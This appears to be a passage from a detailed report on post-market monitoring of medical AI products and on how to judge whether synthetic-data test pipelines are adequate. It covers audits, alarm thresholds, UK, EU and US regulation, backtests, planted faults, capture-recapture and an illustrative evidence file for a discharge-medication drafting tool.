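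The rise in agreement does not establish that Glasgow's readers over-relied on the AI, although MHRA's summary describes it as a pattern of over-reliance. They may have agreed with the AI more because they were tired, because they were inexperienced, or because they learned that it was usually right. One reader could account for much of the trend, as MHRA acknowledges. To show over-reliance, the company would need confirmed diagnoses for the same X-rays and evidence that readers increasingly accepted the AI's *wrong* answers. The rise in agreement was still a good reason to look at those cases, and a test without human readers could not have produced it.

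### Flagging patients unlike the test data

The same input data can show which patients differ from those in the product's tests. The developer keeps a statistical summary of the test set, calculates how far each new patient's data are from it, and flags the patients furthest away. A clinician can then handle these cases without the AI, or at least check its answer more carefully. If the test data were synthetic, the share of patients flagged also gives a running estimate of how much real use the tests did not cover.

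This works only for differences in the information the product receives. The boy who had an appendectomy would not have set off such a flag, because a glucose reading of 171 mg/dL is common in people with type 1 diabetes and the pump had no access to his drug chart. A hospital could connect the two systems, but first it would need a reason to think drugs mattered.

Most flagged cases will also be harmless. If the check flags 5% of patients and the product fails once in 10,000 uses, only 1 in 500 flagged cases will involve a failure, even if the check catches every failure. Doctors who open hundreds of flagged cases and find only harmless causes, such as necklaces, will soon pay less attention to the flags.

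### Auditing a sample of cases

In an audit, experts take a sample of uses, compare the product's output with a confirmed diagnosis or another trustworthy source, and count the errors. This can reveal errors that nobody noticed during ordinary work. If the experts choose the sample at random, they can also estimate how often the product fails.

An audit does not make a rare failure any less rare, however. If auditors recognise 90% of the failures they see, they need to check about 33,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding one that occurs once in 10,000 uses. If they audit a larger share of uses, they reach that number sooner, and fewer patients use the faulty product in the meantime. The table continues the illustrative example:

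| Method | Failures found | Uses before a 95% chance of finding one | Failures by then | Cases audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports only | 2% | 1.5 million | 150 | None |
| Random audit of 1% of uses | 0.9% | 3.3 million | 330 | 33,000 |
| Random audit of 10% of uses | 9% | 330,000 | 33 | 33,000 |
| Audit of the 1% flagged as unusual, if half of failures are among them | 45% | 67,000 | 7 | 670 |

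A random audit of 1% of uses would take longer to find this failure than incident reports, poor as they are. Auditing 10% would find it after 33 failures, compared with 150 for incident reports, but few hospitals could afford the 33,000 expert reviews. An LLM could do the first round of checking, though it might fail on the same cases as the product.

Auditing flagged cases does much better, but only because the example assumes that half of all failures are among them. If failures are no more common in flagged cases than elsewhere, auditing flagged cases is no better than auditing a random 1% of cases. The developer can learn which is true only by auditing some unflagged cases too.

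Small random audits are much better suited to common errors than to rare ones. In TORTUS's shadow run, the software flagged about one note in five even with both safeguards on. An error that frequent would almost certainly appear in the first 20 notes audited. An error that occurs once in 100 notes would probably appear within about 330.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Monitoring needs thresholds for how large a change in any of these measures should trigger a response. MHRA calls setting them an unresolved problem for FAMOS, because there is no clear method for doing so.

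Suppose a hospital audits 200 randomly chosen cases a month and normally finds two errors. Then a software update doubles the error rate, raising the expected number to four. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds at least four errors, it will detect the change after about two months on average, but at the normal error rate it would have a false alarm about every seven months. If it waits for at least six errors, false alarms come only about once in five years, but detecting the doubled rate takes nearly five months on average. Statisticians can improve on both thresholds by adding up small excesses over several months, but they cannot remove the trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms.

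False alarms increase with the number of AI products a hospital monitors. If a hospital has 20 products and checks three measures for each every day, and each measure crosses its threshold by chance on one day in 1,000, it will have about 22 false alarms a year. With a threshold crossed by chance on one day in 100, it will have about 220, and staff will probably start to dismiss them.

Participants at an Airlock workshop in February 2026 were concerned that a series of minor updates could together change a product's risks, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers sensitivity by less than one percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates that each lower it by half a point would all pass, but together they would lower sensitivity by five points. Comparing each version with the original as well as with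 its predecessor would reveal the decline.

Participants also felt that developers should not use a predetermined change control plan for changes whose effects they cannot monitor adequately. But nobody has defined the minimum monitoring that such a plan requires. At a minimum, the developer and the hospital need to agree in advance who investigates an alarm, who can switch the product off and how to restore the previous version. Otherwise, the hospital may detect a problem but keep using the product while people discuss what to do.

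### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Audits are most reliable when the true outcome is known, but often it isn't. The UK invites women for breast screening every three years, so a cancer the AI missed may go undetected until the next appointment. By then the developer may have replaced the product several times.

Hospitals never learn some patients' outcomes. If the AI wrongly labels an X-ray normal, the patient usually has no further tests, so nobody learns of the error unless the patient becomes ill and returns to the same hospital. A hospital that checks only the cases the AI flagged as abnormal will find false alarms but not missed diseases. It can find some of the missed cases by having experts reread a random sample of the "normal" X-rays without seeing the AI's result.

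For rare diseases, the shortage of patients is a further problem. Eye2Gene, another product in the Airlock, uses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. The MHRA notes that evidence from new patients is hard to gather because these conditions are uncommon and patients take a long time to move through the system. If a clinic saw 20 such patients a year and had no failures in 15 years, a failure rate of 1% would still be plausible under the rule of three.

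A product that works can also appear to get worse, because successful early treatment makes correct alerts look false. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to prevent ten of those cases, the share of correct alerts seems to fall from 30% to 20%. A model retrained on these records may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

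A silent trial provides a baseline by recording how predictions and outcomes were related before anyone saw an alert. That baseline becomes less useful as patients and treatments change. Hospitals could renew it by hiding a small random share of alerts, but this means withholding warnings that might save lives. Hiding alerts is easier to justify when doctors do not yet know whether the alerts help. Otherwise, auditors can ask experts whether an alert was reasonable given the information available at the time. This is less objective, but it does not depend on what happened next.

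### Who has to act

In FAMOS, a hospital can examine its own cases in detail. The manufacturer can see anonymised trends from every hospital that uses its product, and bodies such as the MHRA can see combined trends across products, but neither can access individual patients' data. This protects privacy but makes rare failures harder to recognise. If 150 failures are spread over 100 hospitals, each hospital sees one or two and may regard them as bad luck. The manufacturer has enough data to find a pattern, but 150 failures in 1.5 million uses will barely change an average, and it cannot examine the individual cases.

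Someone therefore has to pass on the details of suspicious cases, and many hospitals have no clear arrangement for this. The Commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers specify who is responsible for which risk controls. HTN reports that it is also concerned that frontline staff could be given responsibilities without the support to carry them out. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, the Commission also recommends standardising, where appropriate, how organisations share information about performance and safety.

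Legal liability is unclear too. Mondaq reports that between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents to the call for evidence said the current legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. That uncertainty may discourage reporting, because a hospital that documents an AI error might also document its own failure to catch it.

### The law in late 2026

Great Britain's current rules on post-market surveillance came into force on 16 June 2025, as an amendment to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, collect and analyse evidence from use, and correct problems. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the MHRA, and less if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health. This period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline doesn't apply to failures that nobody recognises.

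These rules apply only to medical devices, which leaves out some of the AI products that clinicians use most. Under recent MHRA guidance described by HTN, software that listens to consultations is not regulated as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. An error in a note can still lead to the wrong treatment, but the manufacturer has no duty under the device rules to look for such errors.

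MHRA plans to publish draft guidance on predetermined change control plans by December 2026, according to Burges Salmon. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) describes a health bill that would let the government create a licensing system for medical devices. Under this system, MHRA could assess products itself instead of relying on the private bodies that do so now. The bill leaves the details to later regulations, but such a system could provide a legal basis for staged authorisation.

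The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, similarly requires manufacturers to plan surveillance and report serious incidents. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. These reports could reveal a growing problem before it causes serious harm, if someone records the less serious incidents.

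The EU's AI Act will add monitoring duties for high-risk AI, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they would start on 2 August 2027 for AI in devices that need an independent assessment before sale. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. The Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems count as high-risk. According to Arnold & Porter, the trade association MedTech Europe responded that devices which combine AI with conventional rules could face legal uncertainty.

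In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them. The FDA can also order more surveillance of some higher-risk devices. The reporting rules do not require manufacturers to audit a random sample of a product's output or to track drift. The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make agreed changes without a new application.

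None of these three systems sets a number of cases to audit or a failure rate that monitoring must be able to detect. A manufacturer that relies mainly on incident reports could therefore meet its reporting duties and still need more than a million uses to learn of a failure like the one in the example.

### Are patients becoming the test set?

Critics object that monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to someone. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence before release because monitoring will follow is, in effect, allowing part of the testing to be done on patients. In the reporting example, about 150 people who never agreed to take part in an experiment experience a harmful error before the first report is likely to arrive.

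Supporters of staged release reply that no test before release can remove this risk. Every new product has a first thousand patients, and a regulator can choose only whether anyone limits their exposure and studies their outcomes. Withholding the product until its failure rate is shown to be below 1 in 10,000 also harms the patients it would have helped. A small first stage with prompt detection can keep the expected number of failures to a few.

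This reply is convincing for failures that developers could not reasonably have found earlier, but it does not justify exposing patients to failures that an easier test would have revealed. A short silent trial would have exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, so there was no benefit in discovering it after release. Staged release is defensible only as a last step, for uncertainty that remains after simulation, tests on real records and silent trials.

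Consent is harder to secure than a limit on numbers. The Commission recommends telling patients when AI is used in their care, but this does not give them a choice. Declining to talk to a chatbot is much more practical than declining an AI system built into the hospital's radiology department, particularly in an emergency. Where patients can choose, the hospital should be able to give them specific information about the risk, for example that nobody has found a serious error in the first 3,000 uses but the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

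Even when they consent, the first patients take on more risk than those who follow, and later patients benefit from what the hospital learns. This is a reason to watch the first group more closely and to make compensation straightforward. HTN reports that the Commission recommends the health departments work together to make sure patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. But an AI error can harm a patient even when everyone involved has acted reasonably, and redress based on substandard care might not cover that patient.

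## What evidence would show that a synthetic pipeline is adequate

Staged release exposes the first patients to any risk that earlier tests failed to remove. To decide whether that risk is acceptable, a regulator needs to know how much evidence of safety a clean result from a synthetic pipeline provides. The pipeline consists of the generator, the simulated setting, the checker that judges the output and the rule for passing.

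### Adequate for which claim?

Suppose a developer advertises an insulin-dosing algorithm as "validated on synthetic data", and a month later it overdoses a child in hospital. The developer can reply that the tests covered adults at home, or that one overdose is compatible with a very low failure rate, and both replies may be true. Nobody can check the advertised claim, because no event could contradict it.

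A checkable claim includes the product version, its use, the type of harm, the highest acceptable rate of that harm and the confidence level. For example, a claim might be that version 2.1 of the algorithm, when used at home by adults with type 1 diabetes, gives a dangerous overdose on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, with 95% confidence. This claim doesn't cover a child in hospital, and parents and doctors can see that from its wording.

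Once the developer has fixed these terms, adequacy has a definite meaning. A pipeline is adequate for a claim if a product that breaks the claim would rarely pass. At 95% confidence, this means

P(pass, given a failure rate at or above the limit) ≤ 5%

AutoMedica's test of 436 answers meets this requirement for a limit of 0.7%, at least for questions like those it used, but not for a limit of 0.1%.

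The requirement also covers conditions that the generator leaves out. Suppose a pipeline never generates the condition that triggers one in ten serious failures. A product with a serious failure then has at least a 10% chance of passing, no matter how many cases the developer runs. So besides a clean result, the developer needs evidence of how often the pipeline misses failures.

### The MHRA and PHG Foundation considerations

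The MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank linked to the University of Cambridge, convened an expert group on synthetic data. Reich and colleagues published the group's considerations in 2025. These considerations are not official MHRA guidance, and they focus on tabular data, leaving out images and free text.

The group expects regulators to look for fidelity, representativeness and transparency. Representativeness means the data reflect the full diversity of the people the product is intended for. Transparency means the developer explains how it made the data and what it assumed. Where fidelity conflicts with privacy, the group would keep the fidelity and protect patients by restricting access to the data. This helps preserve rare cases, which privacy techniques tend to blur.

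Reich and colleagues distinguish four levels of reliance:

| Level | Role of the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 1 | Supplement a real dataset that is already large |
| 2 | Fill gaps in real data, together with expert knowledge or mechanistic modelling |
| 3 | Extend limited real data by interpolating or "boosting" (generating extra cases) |
| 4 | Serve as the main evidence, without further real-world evidence or expert adjustment |

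Developers should generally rely less on synthetic data as the product's risk increases. The group would accept purely synthetic evidence only with a very strong justification. It suggests that regulators may accept some gaps if the developer fills them after release by monitoring more closely for the uncertainty that synthetic data leave and by collecting data over the five years until re-certification.

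This advice limits the weight that a clean result can bear, not the number of simulations a developer should run in search of faults.

The levels work better for a single claim than for a whole product. A developer with data from 50,000 real patients and a few hundred simulated drug interactions is at level 1 overall. But all the evidence that the product handles those interactions safely is simulated, so that claim is at level 2 at best.

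Reich and colleagues also ask developers how much certainty the intended use requires and how synthetic data help to reach it. They suggest no figures, so two developers could both answer honestly and set limits that differ by a factor of 100.

### A test battery for synthetic images

*Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (Jiang, Domingues and Mendes, 2025) proposes a minimum set of tests for synthetic images before anyone reuses a dataset through the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health data. The developer trains one model on real images, one on synthetic images and one on both, then compares them on real images not used in training. Some of those images must come from another hospital or scanner. Radiologists rate how realistic the synthetic images are, and the developer reports how well the ratings agree. Other tests check whether synthetic images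 copy those of real patients and whether performance differs between groups of patients.

This battery is stricter than a similarity score because real images determine the result. But it mainly measures whether synthetic images are good for training, and the TimeDiff results showed that this does not make them equally good for testing. A developer who wants images for testing should also take several finished models, some with known faults, and check whether synthetic and real images expose the same faults.

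Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, explain why no single set of tests suits every use of synthetic data. When the data replace a real dataset, an analysis should give nearly the same result on both. Synthetic data can also simulate what nobody has observed, such as a rare condition or a hypothetical treatment. Data that work well as a replacement may be useless for this kind of simulation, and a good simulation may depart systematically from real proportions. A search for rare failures needs good simulation, but similarity scores measure only how well the data can replace a real dataset.

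### V&V 40 and the FDA's credibility guidance

Engineers have a longer history of deciding when to trust a simulation. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging the credibility of computer models used with medical devices. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation, which compares the model with the real world. The FDA extended the standard in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

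Under the guidance, a developer starts with a specific question about the real world. In an FDA webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan (2024) gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of too broad a question. A better one is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst loads its makers expect. The developer then describes the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering the question and any other evidence that will help answer it.

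The next step is to assess model risk, which combines influence (how much the answer depends on the model) and consequence (how much harm a wrong answer could do). *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* shows how to combine them in a five-by-five grid. If a simulation is the only evidence that an insulin algorithm avoids overdoses, both are high. Adding a silent trial on the same question would lower the influence but not the consequence.

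The developer then chooses the evidence and how rigorous it has to be. For example, a bench test with the lowest grade of rigor tests a single sample, one with the middle grade tests several samples but too few for statistics, and one with the highest grade tests a statistically adequate number. Higher model risk calls for a higher grade. Before collecting the evidence, the developer explains why it would be enough and can ask the FDA for its opinion. Afterwards, the developer judges whether the results are enough.

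A judgment that a pipeline is adequate applies only to the stated use. In *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep*, researchers judged their model credible for low- to medium-risk applications, and only in one mode of operation. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes two uses for one model. One is to check whether a design change, such as a different number of holes, weakens a plate. The other is to predict the strength of plates with new shapes, which takes the model further from the designs already tested.

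The framework covers models built from physical or biological principles, such as the Virginia and Padova insulin simulator. The simulator's 2008 version has 13 differential equations and 26 free parameters, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024). The guidance excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models, so it does not cover the LLM that wrote Philips's radiology reports.

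Even for simulators, the guidance sets no general pass mark. The FDA decides case by case how much credibility a submission needs, according to its transcript of the webinar. V&V 40 also implicitly assumes that developers can validate a model with controlled bench tests, which is rarely possible for a whole virtual patient. One alternative in the guidance is to compare the range of virtual patients with figures for the real population, but a virtual cohort can match those figures and still contain no patients from a rare group.

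*In silico medical device testing*, a study of spinal implants, repeats a warning that a model can be credible for its stated use but have little clinical value because its makers misunderstood the setting in which people would use it. This restates the critics' third step in engineering terms. Vanin, Hagar and Glazier (2026), in *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, address such problems by extending credibility assessment to four layers: the mechanistic model, the synthetic data it produces, the AI and the clinical workflow. They also want validation to check whether a model captures rare but plausible behaviour, not just whether it reproduces individual measurements.

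### No agreed pass mark

Baschet and colleagues report that regulators have no common criteria for accepting synthetic patients as evidence about a medical product. They argue that any future framework should require developers to state what use they validated a dataset for, meet a minimum fidelity that rises with risk, test for privacy leaks and confirm findings on real data. EU device law lists computer modelling as a method of testing before clinical use, but *The computational model lifecycle* notes that no harmonised standard explains how to show that such a model is credible.

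Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues at the US FDA proposed a standard report card in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (2024) because the lack of a common framework was holding back the use of synthetic data. Neither their scorecard nor a later one for images, by Kahaki and colleagues at the FDA, sets pass marks. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a seven-step procedure for AI models that support drug applications. The procedure ends with a decision on whether the model is adequate for its context of use (Orrick, *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models*, 2025). The draft guidance does not cover medical devices.

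Generative AI makes a pass mark harder to define. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency describes on its web page as neither draft nor final guidance. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency is concerned that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be practical.

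The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, in which a device would first take benchmark tests and then undergo clinical confirmation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five forms of confirmation: tests on past patients' data, silent trials, encounters with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Developers would set the acceptance criteria in advance. One proposed benchmark would measure whether a device resists giving false reassurance, the error the Kenyan chatbot made.

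Examinations work for doctors partly because someone who understands a subject can usually answer a reworded question about it. LLM products do this less reliably. SmartGuideline, for example, could answer a question about referral in one wording but not in another. A good benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence that an LLM product can answer untested questions than a good examination result is for a doctor.

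The FDA also asked how large the samples for clinical confirmation should be. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

### Backtests

A regulator can get more direct evidence from a backtest, which checks whether a pipeline would have found failures that later emerged in use. The organisers choose products that have been on sale for several years and list their known serious failures. They give the pipeline's team the original version of each product and only the records and literature that existed before its release. The team runs its usual tests without seeing the list, and independent judges count how many of the listed failures it found.

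If the team finds 18 of 20 failures, the detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even finding 30 out of 30 would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. To show that the pipeline misses fewer than 5% of failures, the team would have to find about 60 without a miss, and to show that it misses fewer than 1%, about 300. By comparison, the study that matched 950 American AI devices to the FDA's database found only 182 recalls, across every type of product and fault.

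Whether 18 of 20 is good enough depends on how often the missed failures occur. Suppose the failures discovered after release in earlier products of the same type added up to 1 in 2,000 uses, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The backtest result is consistent with the pipeline preventing either 90% or only 68% of those failures. Preventing 90% would leave a rate of 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit, but preventing 68% would leave about 1 in 6,000, which exceeds it.

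Hindsight can also inflate the score. Designers who have heard about hydroxyurea will include it in their tests. An LLM's training data may contain Dexcom's 2020 notice about the drug, so the LLM could produce the case even if it can't anticipate new ones. The organisers therefore need an LLM trained before the failure became known, which may mean using an older LLM or a more recent failure.

The judges need a rule for near misses. For example, a test might include acetaminophen but only by mouth, which would have understated the danger to the boy in hospital. Counting such a test as a success would overstate how well the pipeline works. The judges should also count false alarms, because a team that reports thousands of possible failures will include most of the real ones.

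Another bias, which is harder to remove, is that the list contains only failures somebody noticed. If those are also easier to simulate, the pipeline will do better in the backtest than on undiscovered failures.

Neither Reich and colleagues' questions nor Jiang and colleagues' battery includes a backtest. Regulators and manufacturers could start building one from their recall and incident files.

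### Planted faults

A developer without a long list of past failures can have an independent team plant faults in a copy of the product, for example by making it confuse micrograms with milligrams for one drug. The pipeline's team then tries to find them. Philips tested its LLM grader in a similar way. If the team finds 45 of 50 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 78% to 97%.

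That rate applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Software engineers sometimes use it to estimate how many natural faults a product has. If a team finds 90% of the planted faults and 18 natural ones, the product should have about 20 natural faults in total. But the estimate is reliable only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and a fault that has survived months of development is probably harder to find.

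Planted faults can also measure coverage if the triggers come from real patients. The independent team draws patients at random from fresh records, chooses a combination of features from each, and makes the product fail only for that combination. The share of these faults that the pipeline finds indicates the share of real combinations it covers. But if the records do not mention intravenous drugs, no planted fault will depend on one.

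### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers can treat the sandbox and real use as two catches of failures. Suppose the sandbox found 40 different failures, real use revealed 25, and 10 are on both lists. The sandbox found 10 of the 25 field failures, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures that exist, the total is

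N ≈ (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different failures, so about 45 are still unknown. The lists share only 10 failures, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60 to 130 failures in total.

The method fails if the developer repairs the sandbox failures before release, because those failures can no longer occur in use. If the developer repairs all 40, the lists share no failures and the formula divides by zero. To avoid this, the developer can run the unrepaired version in a silent trial and compare the failures found there with those found in the sandbox.

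The formula also assumes that a failure found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both methods tend to find the same easy failures. Suppose a product has 200 failures, 40 easy to find and 160 hard. The sandbox finds 24 easy and 16 hard ones, while real use reveals 20 easy and 5 hard ones. If the overlap within each group is due to chance, the two lists will share about 12 easy failures and perhaps one hard one. The formula then gives a total of about 80, less than half the true number.

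The estimate is instead too high when testers use the sandbox mainly for situations that seldom arise in use, because the lists then share few failures. The estimate also depends on which failures count as the same, since broader categories produce more matches and a lower total. The number of unknown failures doesn't give a failure rate, because 45 unknown failures could each occur once in ten thousand uses or once in ten million.

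### Predictions registered before release

A developer can also check the pipeline against the product's own results. Before each stage of release, the developer files the pipeline's prediction with the regulator, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. Reich and colleagues ask manufacturers how they will assess whether performance has changed from what synthetic data suggested before release, and a registered prediction gives manufacturers a definite baseline for that comparison.

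Predictions about common events are the quickest to test. Results on older mammograms suggested that Google's system would flag 6.5% of women for recall, but it flagged 11.3% at one London service. If the team had registered 6.5% as its prediction, it would have expected 13 flags among the first 200 women and seen about 23. If the true rate were 6.5%, the chance of at least 23 flags would be below 1%.

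When failures are rare, a single stage can rule out only large errors in the predicted failure rate. If the pipeline predicts a rate of 1 in 10,000 and is right, the chance of no failures in 3,000 uses is 74%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 5%. A stage without failures therefore favours the prediction over the higher rate by about 15 to 1. But if the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the chance is 55%, so the same result is almost useless for detecting a twofold error.

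Developers could make their predictions so vague that they always come true. A scoring rule discourages this by scoring each prediction as the logarithm of the probability the developer assigned to what happened. A developer who spreads the probability over every possible outcome gets a poor score whatever happens. With no failures in 3,000 uses, the predicted failure rate of 1 in 10,000 scores ln(0.74), or −0.3, and a predicted rate of 1 in 1,000 scores −3.

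Over several stages, the regulator can also check whether the developer is overconfident. If the developer gives ten independent ranges and says each is 90% likely to contain the result, about nine should contain it. If only five do, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because the chance of five or fewer would be about 1 in 600 if the 90% figure were right.

### An evidence file for a high-risk product

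Consider an imaginary product that uses an LLM to draft the medication list for patients leaving hospital. A doctor signs every list, but a tenfold overdose that slips through could kill. The developer has tested the product mainly on synthetic hospital records and makes this claim:

With 95% confidence, version 1.0 makes a life-threatening error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 drafts when it runs on a named version of the LLM and is used for adults on medical wards.

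The claim is about drafts because the developer cannot know how carefully doctors will read them a year later. The developer allows an error rate of 0.5 in 10,000 for conditions that the synthetic records cover and the same rate for all other conditions. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence. At 97.5% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 3.7.

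For the covered conditions, the developer needs about 74,000 synthetic drafts without a life-threatening error, if such errors are as common on synthetic records as on real ones. If a check of 2,000 real drafts shows that ordinary errors are up to five times as common on real records, roughly the gap that TORTUS AI found in unsupported text, the number rises to 370,000. It rises to 410,000 if the automatic checker also catches only 90% of serious errors. Applying the factor for ordinary errors to life-threatening ones is the weakest part of the file, because the two factors may differ.

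For the other conditions, the developer compares 20,000 fresh records of real hospital stays with the synthetic set and finds 100 (0.5%) in which the patient has a condition that the set lacks. Doctors check the drafts for these 100 stays and find no life-threatening errors. The failure rate in such conditions could still be 3.7%, so they could account for nearly 2 failures in 10,000 drafts overall (0.5% × 3.7%), almost four times the allowance. To meet the allowance, doctors would have to check about 370 such drafts without finding a life-threatening error, which would require about 74,000 fresh records.

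In this example, a direct test of the whole claim would take 30,000 real stays, fewer than the synthetic pipeline requires, but doctors would have to check every draft. With the synthetic pipeline, they check about 2,400.

The complete file might look like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | Result that should stop release |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and test plan, lodged before testing | Others can check the results | The developer relaxes a limit after seeing results |
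| 2,000 real drafts compared with synthetic ones | How far synthetic error rates apply to real records | Ordinary errors are more than five times as common on real records |
| 410,000 synthetic drafts | Error rate in covered conditions | One life-threatening error |
| 74,000 real records, with about 370 drafts checked | Error rate in other conditions | One life-threatening error |
| 60 planted faults | The pipeline detects known kinds of fault | The pipeline misses any of them |
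| Backtest on 20 failures of earlier products | The pipeline finds failures that its designers did not know about | It finds fewer than 18 |
| Silent trial of 5,000 stays at four hospitals, with registered predictions | Performance with local software and current patients | One life-threatening error, or ordinary errors outside the predicted range |
| Staged release, with known errors in some test cases | Doctors catch errors in practice | A life-threatening error in a signed list, or doctors catch fewer errors than predicted |

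Failing the backtest can be reason to stop the release, but passing it is not enough to justify the release. Even if the pipeline found all 20 failures, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, which is too high. The file therefore has to rely on real records for conditions that the pipeline may lack.

If the developer cannot get records from other hospitals, *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) suggests weaker substitutes, such as testing on later patients from the same hospital or running a silent trial. Alshreef would not let synthetic cases replace real ones.

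Stopping at the first life-threatening error is strict. A product that made one such error per million synthetic drafts would fail the synthetic test about 31% of the time. A developer who finds this too strict can plan a larger test that allows a few errors, but has to do so before seeing any results.

Suppose the synthetic drafts are all clean and the silent trial then reveals one life-threatening error. The claim could still be true, because a product exactly at the limit would make at least one such error in 5,000 drafts 39% of the time. The developer should still halt the release until it has found the cause. If the synthetic records included the condition that triggered the error, the generator made that condition too easy to handle, and the other clean results are in doubt. If they did not include it, the developer has to add it, repair the product and restart the count.
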